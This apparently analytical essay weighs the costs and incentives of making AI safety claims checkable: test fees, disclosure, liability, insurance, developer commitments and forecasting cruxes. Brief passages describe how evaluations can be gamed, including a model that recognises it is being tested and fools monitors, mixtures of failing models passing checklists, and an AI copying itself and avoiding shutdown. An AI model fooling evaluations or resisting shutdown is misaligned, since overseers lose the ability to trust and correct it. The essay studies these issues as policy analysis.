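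In 2003 the European Commission estimated that testing and registration would cost the chemicals industry €2.3 billion over 11 years. Companies had registered about 21,500 substances by the last deadline for existing chemicals, in 2018. If the estimate was right, that is roughly €107,000 per substance, far less than the cost of a single trial like Active Site's.

Some of the data was poor. The European Chemicals Agency found gaps in many of the files it examined, and in 2020 the EU raised the minimum share of files the agency must check from 5 to 20 percent. Companies could get a product onto the market by submitting a file, even a poor one, so somebody still had to pay for people to read the files.

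Congress moved American law closer to Europe's in 2016. The EPA no longer has to find the least burdensome rule, and it can charge companies fees and order them to run tests. It must also rule on the safety of a new chemical before anyone can sell it. In 2024 it banned chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that American companies still imported. But older chemicals stay on sale while the EPA evaluates them, so the public still bears more of the risk from missing data than it would under REACH.

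Regulators can copy REACH most easily where they can specify the test. Wagner recommends direct testing requirements only if the instructions leave companies little room to manipulate the results. Many AI evaluations leave more room, since the result can depend on how hard the testers try to draw out a capability.

For these harder cases, Wagner suggests a penalty that applies until a company shows that it does less harm than the regulator assumed. An AI regulator could assume that an untested model can help people make weapons and require the strongest safeguards. The developer could then choose what evidence to offer for lifting them, and would have a reason to choose persuasive evidence.

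### When proof is exact

Under some conditions, companies would reveal everything without a law requiring it. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews this theory, which the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published in 1981.

Suppose the quality of AI models is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Only developers know how good their own models are, and buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. Any developer can prove its model's exact quality for free. If all the developers stay silent, buyers expect 50 and pay 50, so every developer with a model above 50 can earn more by proving its quality. Buyers then realize that the remaining models average only 25, which gives developers with models above 25 a reason to prove their quality too. This continues until only the developer with the worst model has nothing to gain from proof.

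If proof costs money, the process stops early. Call the cost *c*, and suppose everyone below some quality *t* stays silent. Silent models then sell for their average quality, *t*/2. A developer exactly at *t* gets *t* − *c* by proving its quality and *t*/2 by staying silent, and is indifferent when these are equal:

> t − c = t/2, so t = 2c

If proof costs 10, the bottom 20 percent of developers don't provide it. If it costs 40, the bottom 80 percent don't, including many with good models. If it costs 50 or more, no developer provides it.

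This seems a strong argument for subsidizing proof, but a subsidy would also quadruple spending on it. If the government paid 30 of the 40, developers would face a cost of 10, and the silent share would fall from 80 to 20 percent. Without the subsidy, a fifth of developers spend 40 each, an average of 8 across all developers. With it, four-fifths would supply proof costing 40 each, an average of 32, of which taxpayers would pay 24.

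In the model, society as a whole gains nothing from that money. The average price stays at 50, because better developers gain exactly what worse ones lose. Dranove and Jin report a similar result by Boyan Jovanovic, who found that compulsory disclosure is wasteful if cost is the only thing stopping sellers from disclosing. A subsidy for AI safety evidence is therefore worth its cost only if it changes what someone does, for example by keeping a dangerous model off the market.

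The theory also assumes that buyers notice silence and care about it. Many restaurants did not publish their hygiene reports until the law required it. Someone who buys an AI model to write software may not care whether it could help a stranger make a virus. Even a relatively safe developer may prefer silence if its evidence would frighten customers away from the whole industry. Dranove and Jin use this to explain why no cigarette company wanted to discuss long-term harm, even if some cigarettes were less harmful.

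A law that forces companies to publish whatever they find can make them investigate less. For example, a drug company that has to disclose every study of side effects might run fewer studies. An AI law should therefore require some minimum tests as well as publication, so that developers can't avoid disclosure by not testing.

### When an unsafe product can pass

Because real tests make mistakes, the cost of testing is useful. *An economic theory of statistical testing* (Tetenov, 2016) and *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) study a company that knows more about its product than the regulator does and must pay for a test before selling it.

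Let alpha be the probability that an unsafe product passes. A company that knows its product is unsafe will still apply if alpha times the profit from approval is more than the cost of the test. To keep such companies out, the regulator needs

> alpha ≤ cost of the test / profit from approval

The same test can therefore be strict enough for a small product and far too lax for a large one.

| Cost to the developer | Profit if the model passes | Highest alpha that deters a bluff |
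|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $200 million | 2.5% |
| $5 million | $50 billion | 0.01% |
| $1.25 billion | $50 billion | 2.5% |
| Nothing | Any amount | 0% |

A free test deters developers from submitting unsafe models only if no unsafe model can pass. A $5 million fee barely deters a developer that could earn $50 billion by passing, because even a one in a thousand chance of passing would be worth $50 million.

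In an example from Bates and colleagues, a drug trial costs $10 million and passes 5 percent of useless drugs and 80 percent of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, the maker of a useless drug would lose $5 million on average by running the trial, so it has no reason to apply. If approval is worth $1 billion, the maker would gain $40 million on average. With 20 useless drugs for every effective one, 56 percent of approved drugs would then be useless, although the trial hasn't changed.

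They also apply the rule to simplified versions of the FDA's standards, assuming that the final trials cost $50 million. A company normally needs two successful trials, and a placebo would pass both only 0.0625 percent of the time. Submitting a placebo would therefore lose money on average if approval were worth $10 billion, but make money if it were worth $100 billion. If one success out of two were enough, as it was for Aduhelm, submitting a placebo would make an average profit of $444 million even with approval worth $10 billion.

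The rule can also show that a standard is too strict. Tetenov calculates that an alpha of about 15 percent, three times the usual 5 percent, would be low enough to deter bluffs in an average late-stage drug trial. These results suggest that a regulator should demand stronger evidence for a more profitable model, even if it looks no more dangerous than a less profitable one.

A developer's decision to pay for a test is also evidence. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) shows how a regulator can use what a company reveals by choosing to run a trial. A developer that pays $5 million for a chance at $200 million must think it has at least a 2.5 percent chance of passing. If the prize is $50 billion, the same payment shows only that the developer thinks its chance is at least one in ten thousand. Almost any developer would think that, so the regulator learns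 almost nothing.

A regulator could reach an alpha of 0.01 percent by requiring a model to pass two independent tests, each with an alpha of 1 percent. A safe model that passes each test 80 percent of the time would pass both only 64 percent of the time, so some safe models would have to wait. The tests would also have to fail for different reasons, because a model that recognizes when it is being tested could fool both.

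Developers can also weaken a test before they pay for it. Bates and colleagues note that a bluffer would choose small trials, which cost less and give luck a larger role. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025) therefore lets companies choose their sample size as well as whether to apply. An AI developer could also test models privately first. With 20 unrelated versions of an unsafe model and an alpha of 2.5 percent, the chance that at least one would pass is about 40 percent. If the developer could find that version with a close copy of the official test, it would pay the fee only once. Keeping the test questions secret would make this harder.

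### Paying for proof without paying for bluffs

The two models lead to opposite advice because one assumes exact proof and the other assumes a fallible test. With exact proof, a bad developer can never pass, so a high price only keeps good developers from proving themselves. A bad developer may pass a fallible test by luck, and the price deters it from trying.

AI evaluations are fallible, so the second model seems closer to the truth for large developers. But it assumes a developer knows its AI system is unsafe, and several developers have been unsure whether theirs could help a beginner make a weapon. A fee can't screen out a risk the developer doesn't know about, and it may stop a small company from finding out.

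One solution is to give the money back to developers that pass. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) studies a subsidy of this kind, in which the regulator pays part of a company's trial costs only if it approves the product. In simulations based on public data about antibiotics, the benefit to society was more than 35 percent higher than with standard trials. Some of that gain may come from running the trial in stages, which lets a company stop early if the results are poor. The model assumes that neither the company nor the regulator knows how good the product is, so it doesn't test how the subsidy affects developers that bluff.

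Under the screening rule, the timing of the subsidy seems to matter a great deal. In the earlier example of a $5 million test and a $200 million profit, if the government pays 80 percent of the cost in advance, the developer risks only $1 million, and alpha has to fall from 2.5 to 0.5 percent. If it refunds 80 percent after a pass, alpha has to fall only to 2.45 percent, because a bluffer who fails still loses the full $5 million. A small developer might need a loan to pay at the start, but the loan wouldn't weaken the test as long as the developer had to repay it after failing.

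A regulator could also let a developer earn more as its evidence improves. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, show how to do this without making bluffs profitable. The regulator keeps a running score of the evidence. An unsafe product has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching a score of 100, a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever reaching 10,000, and so on. The regulator then divides each reward by the score needed to earn it. If the results add up to no more than the entry fee, a company with an unsafe product can't expect to profit, no matter when it stops.

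A developer that pays a $5 million fee might earn up to $200 million from a limited release once its model's score reached 100, and $30 billion more from a general release once the score reached 10,000. If the model were unsafe, the developer would earn on average at most $200 million/100 + $30 billion/10,000 = $5 million, which equals the fee.

Staged releases are already common in AI, so this could be practical. But the scheme limits what the developer earns, and the damage could be much larger than those earnings. A few hundred customers might bring in little revenue and still include someone who wants to make a weapon.

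### Liability

If a test fee is too small to worry a large developer, the law could put more of the developer's money at risk. The most familiar way is liability, which makes a company pay for the harm it causes. Liability also gives the company a reason to buy evidence, since finding a fault before release may be much cheaper than paying for the damage.

Liability would have to be very large to deter a bluff on its own. If the test costs $5 million, alpha is 2.5 percent and $50 billion is at stake, an unsafe model's expected damages would have to reach $49.8 billion before the remaining $200 million profit was too small to justify the fee.

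Few companies could pay for the worst accidents. Suppose a developer has $10 billion in assets and a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer can't lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is only $10 million a year. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof". It would have little financial reason to spend more than $10 million a year to prevent the accident, even though society would gain from spending up to $1 billion.

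Liability can also discourage research. An injured person usually has to prove that the product caused the harm, and the company's own studies may be the best evidence. Wagner argues that this makes ignorance a sensible legal strategy. But a lack of research can also hurt the company in court. The drug company Merrell Dow did little safety testing on its morning sickness drug Bendectin before selling it, which contributed to early losses in lawsuits. Later research found that the drug caused birth defects extremely rarely, if at all, so Merrell Dow would have been better off having that evidence from the start.

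Courts already hold destroyed evidence against whoever destroyed it, sometimes by making that party prove it didn't cause the harm. They would find it harder to do the same to a developer that never ran the tests, unless a law or industry standard specified which tests it should have run.

### Insurance

An insurer that must pay for an accident has its own reasons to ask for evidence. It can inspect a developer, charge more for careless practices or refuse coverage. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when this reduces harm overall. Insurance also weakens a company's motive to be careful, since someone else will pay, so harm falls only if the insurer's checks more than make up for that.

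Suppose the law required the developer with $10 billion in assets to carry $100 billion of cover. At a 1 in 1,000 risk, a fair premium would be $100 million a year, ten times the expected loss it faces without insurance. If it could show that the true risk was 1 in 10,000, the premium would fall to $10 million. The $90 million saved each year would pay for more than 40 trials like Active Site's. The developer would pay for the evidence, and the insurer would lose money by accepting a weak study.

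Insurers have a mixed record. Trout describes cases where they spread good safety practices, funded research and lobbied for stricter rules. In other cases they underpriced their policies to win customers, or encouraged clients to complete checklists and hide information. Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that hurt people other than a company's customers, because ordinary competition does little to prevent those.

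Insurance policies usually exclude such catastrophes, so Trout doesn't expect a market to appear unaided. Trout proposes a narrow legal requirement for a few major developers to insure against catastrophic risks. A single specialized insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its customers, would cover all of these developers. A developer couldn't meet the requirement by setting up an insurer that it alone owned.

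The single insurer would prevent developers from shopping around for the most lenient insurer, as bond issuers could shop around for lenient rating agencies. In a mutual, each developer would also have a reason to want the others inspected, because it would share their losses. But the members might agree to be lenient with one another, or use inspections to learn their rivals' secrets, so the mutual, like the pooled funds that others have proposed for audits, would need independent inspectors.

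Pricing is the hardest problem, because if estimates of the risk differ a hundredfold, so will the fair price. An insurer would probably charge a high price at first, which would work like the penalty Wagner proposes for companies that haven't produced data. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and so has a professional interest in the subject, although the company didn't fund the research.

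### Rules that a mix of bad models can pass

Some rules leave a loophole no matter how much money is at stake. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) extends the screening model to AI companies whose models a regulator can test but not inspect internally. A company pays an entry fee and receives a license that limits its earnings according to the test results. The regulator wants every company that breaks the rule to expect a loss and every company that follows it to expect a profit.

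Their main theorem gives the condition under which such a license exists. In plain words, any random mix of models that break the rule must also count as breaking it. (The set of failing results must also include its own boundary, which is a technical matter.)

Suppose the rule requires a model to refuse more than 70 percent of dangerous requests about biology and more than 70 percent about hacking. Model A refuses all the biology requests and half the hacking ones, while model B does the reverse, so both break the rule. A company could send each request to A or B at random. The combined service would refuse 75 percent of both kinds and comply, even though the company hasn't improved either model.

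The regulator can't fix this by adjusting the license. In the simplest case, the license depends on the answer to one randomly chosen request. If neither A nor B can expect to earn back the fee, the mix can't either, because its expected earnings are halfway between theirs. But an honest model that refuses 75 percent of both kinds would give the same answers as the mix, so it would lose money too. The regulator therefore has to either let in a company that breaks the rule or turn away one that follows it. Testing more requests would make A and B easier to catch, but it wouldn't distinguish the mix from the honest model if the regulator saw only whether each request was refused.

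Safety rules are often checklists, and Singh and colleagues point out that checklists usually fail this condition. A regulator could be stricter and reject anything that a mix of bad models could imitate, though this would also reject some honest companies. Or it could set a minimum for a weighted average, which does meet the condition. Requiring the two refusal rates to average at least 80 percent, for example, would exclude A, B and every mix of them. But it would admit a model that refused every biology request and only 65 percent of the hacking ones, which is a poor result if hacking is the greater danger.

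Singh and colleagues also tested a license on two models that identify birds in photographs. One relied on the background, because most of the water birds in its training photographs appeared over water. The other had learned to rely on it less. With an entry fee of 15 and earnings capped at 250, the model that relied less on the background reached the cap, while the other never earned back its fee. Most of the difference came from hard examples, such as water birds on land. A regulator that used only typical photographs could hardly have told the models apart, so someone had to know in advance what kind of failure to look for.

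## How people behave when precise claims can be used against them

A regulator can set the price of a test, but developers also make many promises and forecasts voluntarily. If being precise becomes too burdensome, they can be vaguer or say nothing.

A funder can pay for the work of making a claim precise, but the developer still bears the risk that people will use its exact wording against it. Suppose a developer spends $200,000 defining and testing a safety threshold, and has a 10 percent chance of later missing it and losing $10 million in sales and goodwill. The expected loss is $1 million, so a grant that covered all the work would remove only a sixth of the developer's total expected cost.

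A company takes the most risk by making precise claims when its competitors don't. Suppose two developers have equally capable models. One promises to stop training if its model solves 60 percent of the problems on a hacking test, while the other promises "appropriate measures" if the risks become severe. If both models then solve 62 percent, the first developer has to stop or publicly break its promise, while the second can continue without anyone being able to show that it did anything wrong. A company that chooses loose wording for this reason is being strategically vague. But other companies may be vague because they don't know enough to be exact, and outsiders can rarely tell the difference.

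The leading developers' safety policies already varied in precision by early 2025. Google DeepMind listed protections that it "may" apply. OpenAI said that if a model reached its highest risk level, it would "focus our efforts" on safety and would make the model more capable only if it could "reasonably assure" itself that this was safe. Anthropic was often more specific, but it too promised security that would make certain attackers "unlikely" to steal a model, without defining "unlikely".

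### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He added that OpenAI "may totally fail at this goal". A reporter at The Information called it a "very specific prediction", but Altman was less specific about the systems than about the dates. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* quotes him as saying that OpenAI would build the researcher and "define what that means", rather than try to satisfy everyone with a definition of artificial general intelligence.

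OpenAI gradually explained what it meant by an intern. In March 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described a system that could take on tasks "that would take a person a few days", according to The Decoder. A month later, the interviewer in *OpenAI’s Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code* (2026) asked how he would know when OpenAI had built one. Pachocki said an intern would differ from a full researcher in how long it could work mostly alone and how specific its instructions had to be, but he didn't name a test or a pass mark.

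On September 6, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached the goal "according to our measurements". OpenAI now defined the intern as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition still didn't specify how often the system had to succeed. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the result.

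OpenAI's evidence included how much researchers used AI agents, which is easy to measure but a poor indicator of what the agents achieved. The company also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. A human intern needs help too, so this is compatible with OpenAI's announcement, but the phrase "under human direction" doesn't specify how much help the agents need.

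The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarizes newer figures that OpenAI published in November. Between March and October, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents finished without help rose from 23 to 46 percent, and their success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks from 13 to 35 percent. Researchers had also changed which tasks they delegated, so some of the improvement may have come from choosing more suitable ones.

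If "a few days" means two or three eight-hour days, an intern should be able to handle some tasks that take 16 to 24 hours. A month after OpenAI announced success, its agents were managing only about a third of tasks that take a person half a day to a day. That would meet a pass mark of 30 percent but not one of 50 percent. OpenAI hadn't set a pass mark in advance, so we can't tell from the November figures whether it met its goal.

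OpenAI still deserves credit for publishing its figures, since they give outsiders grounds to question its own announcement. A developer that had never set a date, or had kept its figures private, would have faced fewer questions. Setting a pass mark in October 2025 would have taken very little work, and the drawback for OpenAI would have been almost entirely the risk of being seen to miss it. OpenAI could have said, for example, that agents would finish at least half of a random sample of two-day tasks, and let an outsider draw the sample.

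### Definitions supplied by an outsider

Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90 percent of code became checkable largely because Ryan Greenblatt supplied the missing definitions in a Redwood Research post. He counted code that Anthropic's employees wrote or might otherwise have written, even if much of it would never have existed without AI. He excluded synthetic data and code that models produce during training.

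These were Greenblatt's rules, though, and Amodei had never agreed to them. An outsider can define the terms of a claim but can't make the person who made it accept the definition. In September 2025, six months after the forecast, Amodei said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code, and that people had thought him wrong because the company hadn't fired 90 percent of its engineers. Greenblatt replied that 70 percent is very different from 90. He worried more about Amodei's reluctance to admit a miss than about how bold the forecast was, because Anthropic wants the public to trust what it says about AI's abilities and risks.

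Amodei hedged the next part of his forecast, saying that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all code. Greenblatt defended him on this point because people who quote the forecast often drop the "may". In January 2026 Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, said that AI wrote 100 percent of his code (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*). One engineer's experience can't confirm a forecast about a whole company or industry, but because Amodei said "may", his forecast wouldn't have been wrong even if AI had written far less code.

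In March 2025, when Anthropic sent the White House recommendations on AI policy, it wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", meaning systems that would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. In the document it submitted, it wrote only that they "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027".

Greenblatt tried to make this forecast precise as well, in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* He asked what probability Anthropic meant, because some of its statements sounded like more than 50 percent and others like more than 25. If powerful AI doesn't arrive in time, a forecast of 25 percent will score about 0.6 bits better than one of 50 percent (log₂(0.75/0.50)). If it does arrive in time, the 50 percent forecast will score one bit better. Until Anthropic chooses a number, it can decide afterwards which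 one it meant.

Greenblatt wrote down his own expectations in November 2025, so he could be shown to be wrong too. He thought the forecast would be clearly wrong by the middle of 2027. Redwood Research expected that by early 2027 AI might roughly double the speed of research engineering at the leading companies, and would succeed more often than not at tasks that take an engineer a full day.

The latest figures allow a rough comparison. In October, OpenAI's agents had a 35 percent success rate on tasks of up to a day, which is below that success rate. But METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on benchmarks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. When engineers work twice as fast, overall progress normally speeds up by less than that, so Greenblatt may have been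 too cautious about the speed-up. Anthropic's forecast has a few months left. AI might already meet the standard in mathematics, but the forecast covers most disciplines and doesn't specify who would compare the models with Nobel Prize winners.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

A promise can be expensive for a company to keep, as well as embarrassing to break. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, to pause developing and deploying models if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before they reached the next capability level. Anthropic removed that promise in the third version, which took effect on February 24, 2026. According to the website Mentat, a pause now applies only if Anthropic judges itself to be leading the race.

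Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of "public goals that we will openly grade our progress towards" (Anthropic, 2026), which it says are not hard commitments. One goal is to launch ambitious research projects on information security. Anyone could check whether Anthropic had launched them, but that wouldn't show that its models were any harder to steal. Another goal is to develop a way of attacking its own systems that finds more flaws than the hundreds of people in its bug bounty program combined. Achieving that would mean more, but people could easily disagree about whether Anthropic had done it.

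Anthropic gave three main reasons for the change. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had turned toward competitiveness and growth, and no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND had described one such requirement, a standard of security against the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible". *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's argument that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

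Anthropic had never fully defined the protections that the highest levels of its policy would require, so it could have technically kept the promise by defining them in a way that made compliance easy. It considered this and decided that it would undermine the spirit of the policy. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that officially breaking a commitment now shows more integrity than silently breaking it later. But he also thought Anthropic had basically given up on hard commitments and would now release models whenever it found its own arguments reasonable.

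The old policy had some effect at first. Anthropic says it built better filters for questions about chemical and biological weapons to comply with it, and the company activated the stricter protections in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of the original policy. Anthropic dropped the promise when keeping it might have meant stopping while its rivals carried on. This is good evidence that a company is unlikely to keep a promise alone when doing so would badly hurt its business. It is weaker evidence that embarrassment makes companies vague, because Anthropic also stood to lose revenue and fall behind its rivals if it paused.

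Anthropic now promises less but discloses more. It has to publish a risk report every three to six months, explain where its protections fall short of what it recommends for the whole industry, and in some circumstances submit the report to outside reviewers. Readers can learn a lot from these reports, but they can no longer point to a line that Anthropic said it would not cross. They also have to keep track of the wording, since Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further revisions between April 2 and July 8.

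### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Outsiders also depend on employees willing to explain what happened inside a company, and those employees can lose their jobs. On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. A week later the three published a letter denying that they had mishandled sensitive information, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026).

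OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details.

Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He replied that "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor. The letter says he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

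Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. If OpenAI is right, the three broke a legitimate rule, and companies will be reluctant to let evaluators in if their own staff ignore limits on what to share. If the researchers are right, OpenAI punished people for helping an evaluator it had invited. Most of their former colleagues probably don't know who is right either, so the safest way for them to answer an evaluator is to say less. The dismissals could therefore discourage openness even if they were justified. METR already has to consider its future access when it writes a report, and cautious employees would also give it less information.

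Nobody outside OpenAI knows how large this effect is. The letter says former colleagues have become "afraid to speak", but the people who wrote it have a stake in the dispute. Similar complaints came earlier. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* covers an earlier pair of dismissals, and the former employee Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of advanced AI. OpenAI has kept publishing since October, including the November figures on its agents. But the company chose to release those figures, so they are weak evidence of whether individual employees feel free to contradict it.

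### Making precision less risky

If all developers had to answer the same questions, none would lose by being precise first. OpenAI says that it and other companies should have to report their progress toward AI that improves itself. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki has called for mandatory safety rules. OpenAI also backed the FRONTIER Act in September. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that the bill at that point would have required leading developers to embed outside evaluators.

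Equal duties would need common definitions. Anthropic has reported that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the figure relies partly on Claude's own ratings. OpenAI instead reports that its agents succeed at 46 percent of the tasks people delegate to them. Nobody can tell from these figures which company has automated more of its research. A regulator could write one definition and have each developer supply only the number, which would leave much less room for strategic wording.

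Elon Musk has suggested that the leading American and Chinese developers test each other's models before release. Rivals would have the skill and motive to find faults, but they would also have a motive to exaggerate them or to agree to go easy on each other. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" unless there are also measurement standards and an obligation to fix what the testers find.

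Developers also need room to make honest mistakes. On October 6, OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, revised 14 others, and recorded the changes in a public history. Punishing OpenAI for this would only teach it to publish less. Forecasters need similar treatment. Someone who gives a 65 percent chance to each of 20 events should expect about seven of them not to happen. If critics treat each of the seven as a failure, the forecaster will learn to replace percentages with vague words like "could".

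American securities law protects many company forecasts from investors' lawsuits if the forecasts come with meaningful warnings. Companies have responded by attaching long lists of things that might go wrong. A similar rule for AI would work better if it protected only forecasts that include a date, a probability and criteria for judging whether they came true, so that warnings alone wouldn't be enough.

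Penalties for false safety statements could encourage developers to be vague if honest errors are punished too. Suppose a law fined developers $1 million for any materially false safety statement, even an honest one. A developer that reported an exact failure rate, with a 5 percent chance of being wrong, would face an expected fine of $50,000, while one that called failures "rare" would face almost none. The law could excuse honest errors, fine developers more than $50,000 for leaving a required question unanswered, or do both. Excusing honest errors is fairer, but regulators would then need access to internal records to determine whether an error was honest.

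Whistleblower laws typically protect employees who report danger or lawbreaking to the authorities. Korbak's dispute with OpenAI was instead about a conversation with an evaluator the company had invited. Before an investigation starts, the developer and the evaluator could agree in writing on what employees may share and who decides doubtful cases, and the developer could promise not to punish anyone who stays within those limits. This would protect the company too, since it could point to the exact rule an employee had broken. Amodei has proposed giving evaluators "employee-like access", which would let them look up many answers themselves instead of relying on an employee to take the risk of sharing them.

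## Do checkable claims change decisions, and can AI make them cheap?

Making a claim checkable is worth paying for only if somebody would act differently depending on the result. Suppose a developer is considering a safeguard that costs $10 million and would prevent an accident costing $500 million. The safeguard is worth buying if the chance of the accident is above 2 percent. If the developer thinks the chance is 20 percent, and a test would change that estimate to either 28 or 16 percent, it will install the safeguard either way, so the test is worth nothing for this decision.

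Now suppose the developer starts at 2.5 percent. The test has a 40 percent chance of raising that to 4 percent and a 60 percent chance of lowering it to 1.5 percent. After a reassuring result, the developer can skip the $10 million safeguard and accept an expected loss of $7.5 million, which saves $2.5 million. A 60 percent chance of that saving makes the test worth up to $1.5 million. The test moves the estimate much less than in the previous example, but a reassuring result takes it below 2 percent, where the safeguard costs more than the expected loss it would prevent.

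There is little public evidence of forecasts changing decisions about AI, partly because the Forecasting Research Institute keeps most of its examples confidential. Two of the institute's studies instead measured how much the answer to a precise question would change people's minds.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse so deep that the population or the world economy stayed tiny for a million years. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the group as eleven skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven people concerned about AI, mostly safety researchers.

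The institute paid participants by the hour. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They debated online and in about 35 moderated calls, and had to summarize each other's views. By the end, each side could state the other's best arguments well, but their estimates had barely changed. The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned participants' median fell from 25 to 20 percent. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them gave the policy response to AI as the reason.

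Participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be settled soon, usually by 2030, and would change their minds about 2100. They and the staff came up with about 250 ideas. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. In the median pair of one skeptic and one concerned participant, the estimates were 22.7 percentage points apart. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow that gap by roughly 5 percent, to about 21.5 points. If each further question closed the same share of the remaining gap, halving it would take about 13 questions. The real number could be higher, because the answers probably overlap.

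Part of the reason is that someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent can't consistently expect more than a one in ten chance of ever raising that estimate to 1 percent. The median skeptic gave METR only a 1 percent chance of finding such an AI, and would respond to that finding by raising their estimate of the risk of catastrophe from about 0.1 to 1 percent. That tenfold increase would hardly affect a gap of more than 20 percentage points. The Forecasting Research Institute adds that a single question is unlikely to settle a disagreement this large, because if one could, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

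Precise wording may not have led both sides to picture the same event, either. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that when asked whether an AI will resist being shut down, a worried person may imagine it defying a government, while a skeptic may imagine something harmless that technically meets the criteria.

Some popular topics were useless as cruxes. The median person in each group would not change their risk estimate after learning whether the US economy would grow unusually fast by 2030, or whether the government would require tests before a model's release. Many participants cared more about what their peers would come to think. The median concerned participant would lower their estimate to 6 percent if respected alignment researchers became less worried. This is reasonable if those researchers had seen good evidence, but somebody would still have to produce that evidence.

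The gap may also matter less for policy than it seems. One skeptic thought governments should respond the same way whether the chance of AI killing most of humanity is 1 percent or 25 percent. An official who agrees has little reason to pay for narrowing the gap, and would do better to find out which precautions work.

### How much a question can tell you

The institute ranks questions by their value of information, which is how much someone expects the answer to improve their forecast. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20 percent. She thinks there is a 35 percent chance that an AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. Her estimate of a catastrophe will rise to 28 percent if one does and fall to 15.7 percent if none does.

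If the answer is yes, and 28 percent is then the right probability, her new forecast will beat her old one on average by

> 0.28 × log₂(0.28/0.20) + 0.72 × log₂(0.72/0.80) = 0.026 bits

The same calculation gives 0.009 bits if the answer is no. Weighting the two values by the probability of each answer gives 0.35 × 0.026 + 0.65 × 0.009, or about 0.015 bits. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would give her 0.72 bits, so the question gives her about 2 percent of the most she could learn. That was roughly typical of the questions that ranked highly with the concerned group.

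The measure gives low scores to questions about dramatic but unlikely events. If something with a one in a thousand chance would raise Alice's estimate to 90 percent, asking about it would score only about a ninth as high as asking about self-copying. But the measure doesn't show whether an answer would change what she does, because her numbers are the same as those of the developer who would install the safeguard either way.

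### Asking experts for better questions

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each to find more informative questions. Interviewees estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named plausible events that would greatly change their estimates. The best questions would win a $1,000 prize. The team turned the answers into 75 precise questions.

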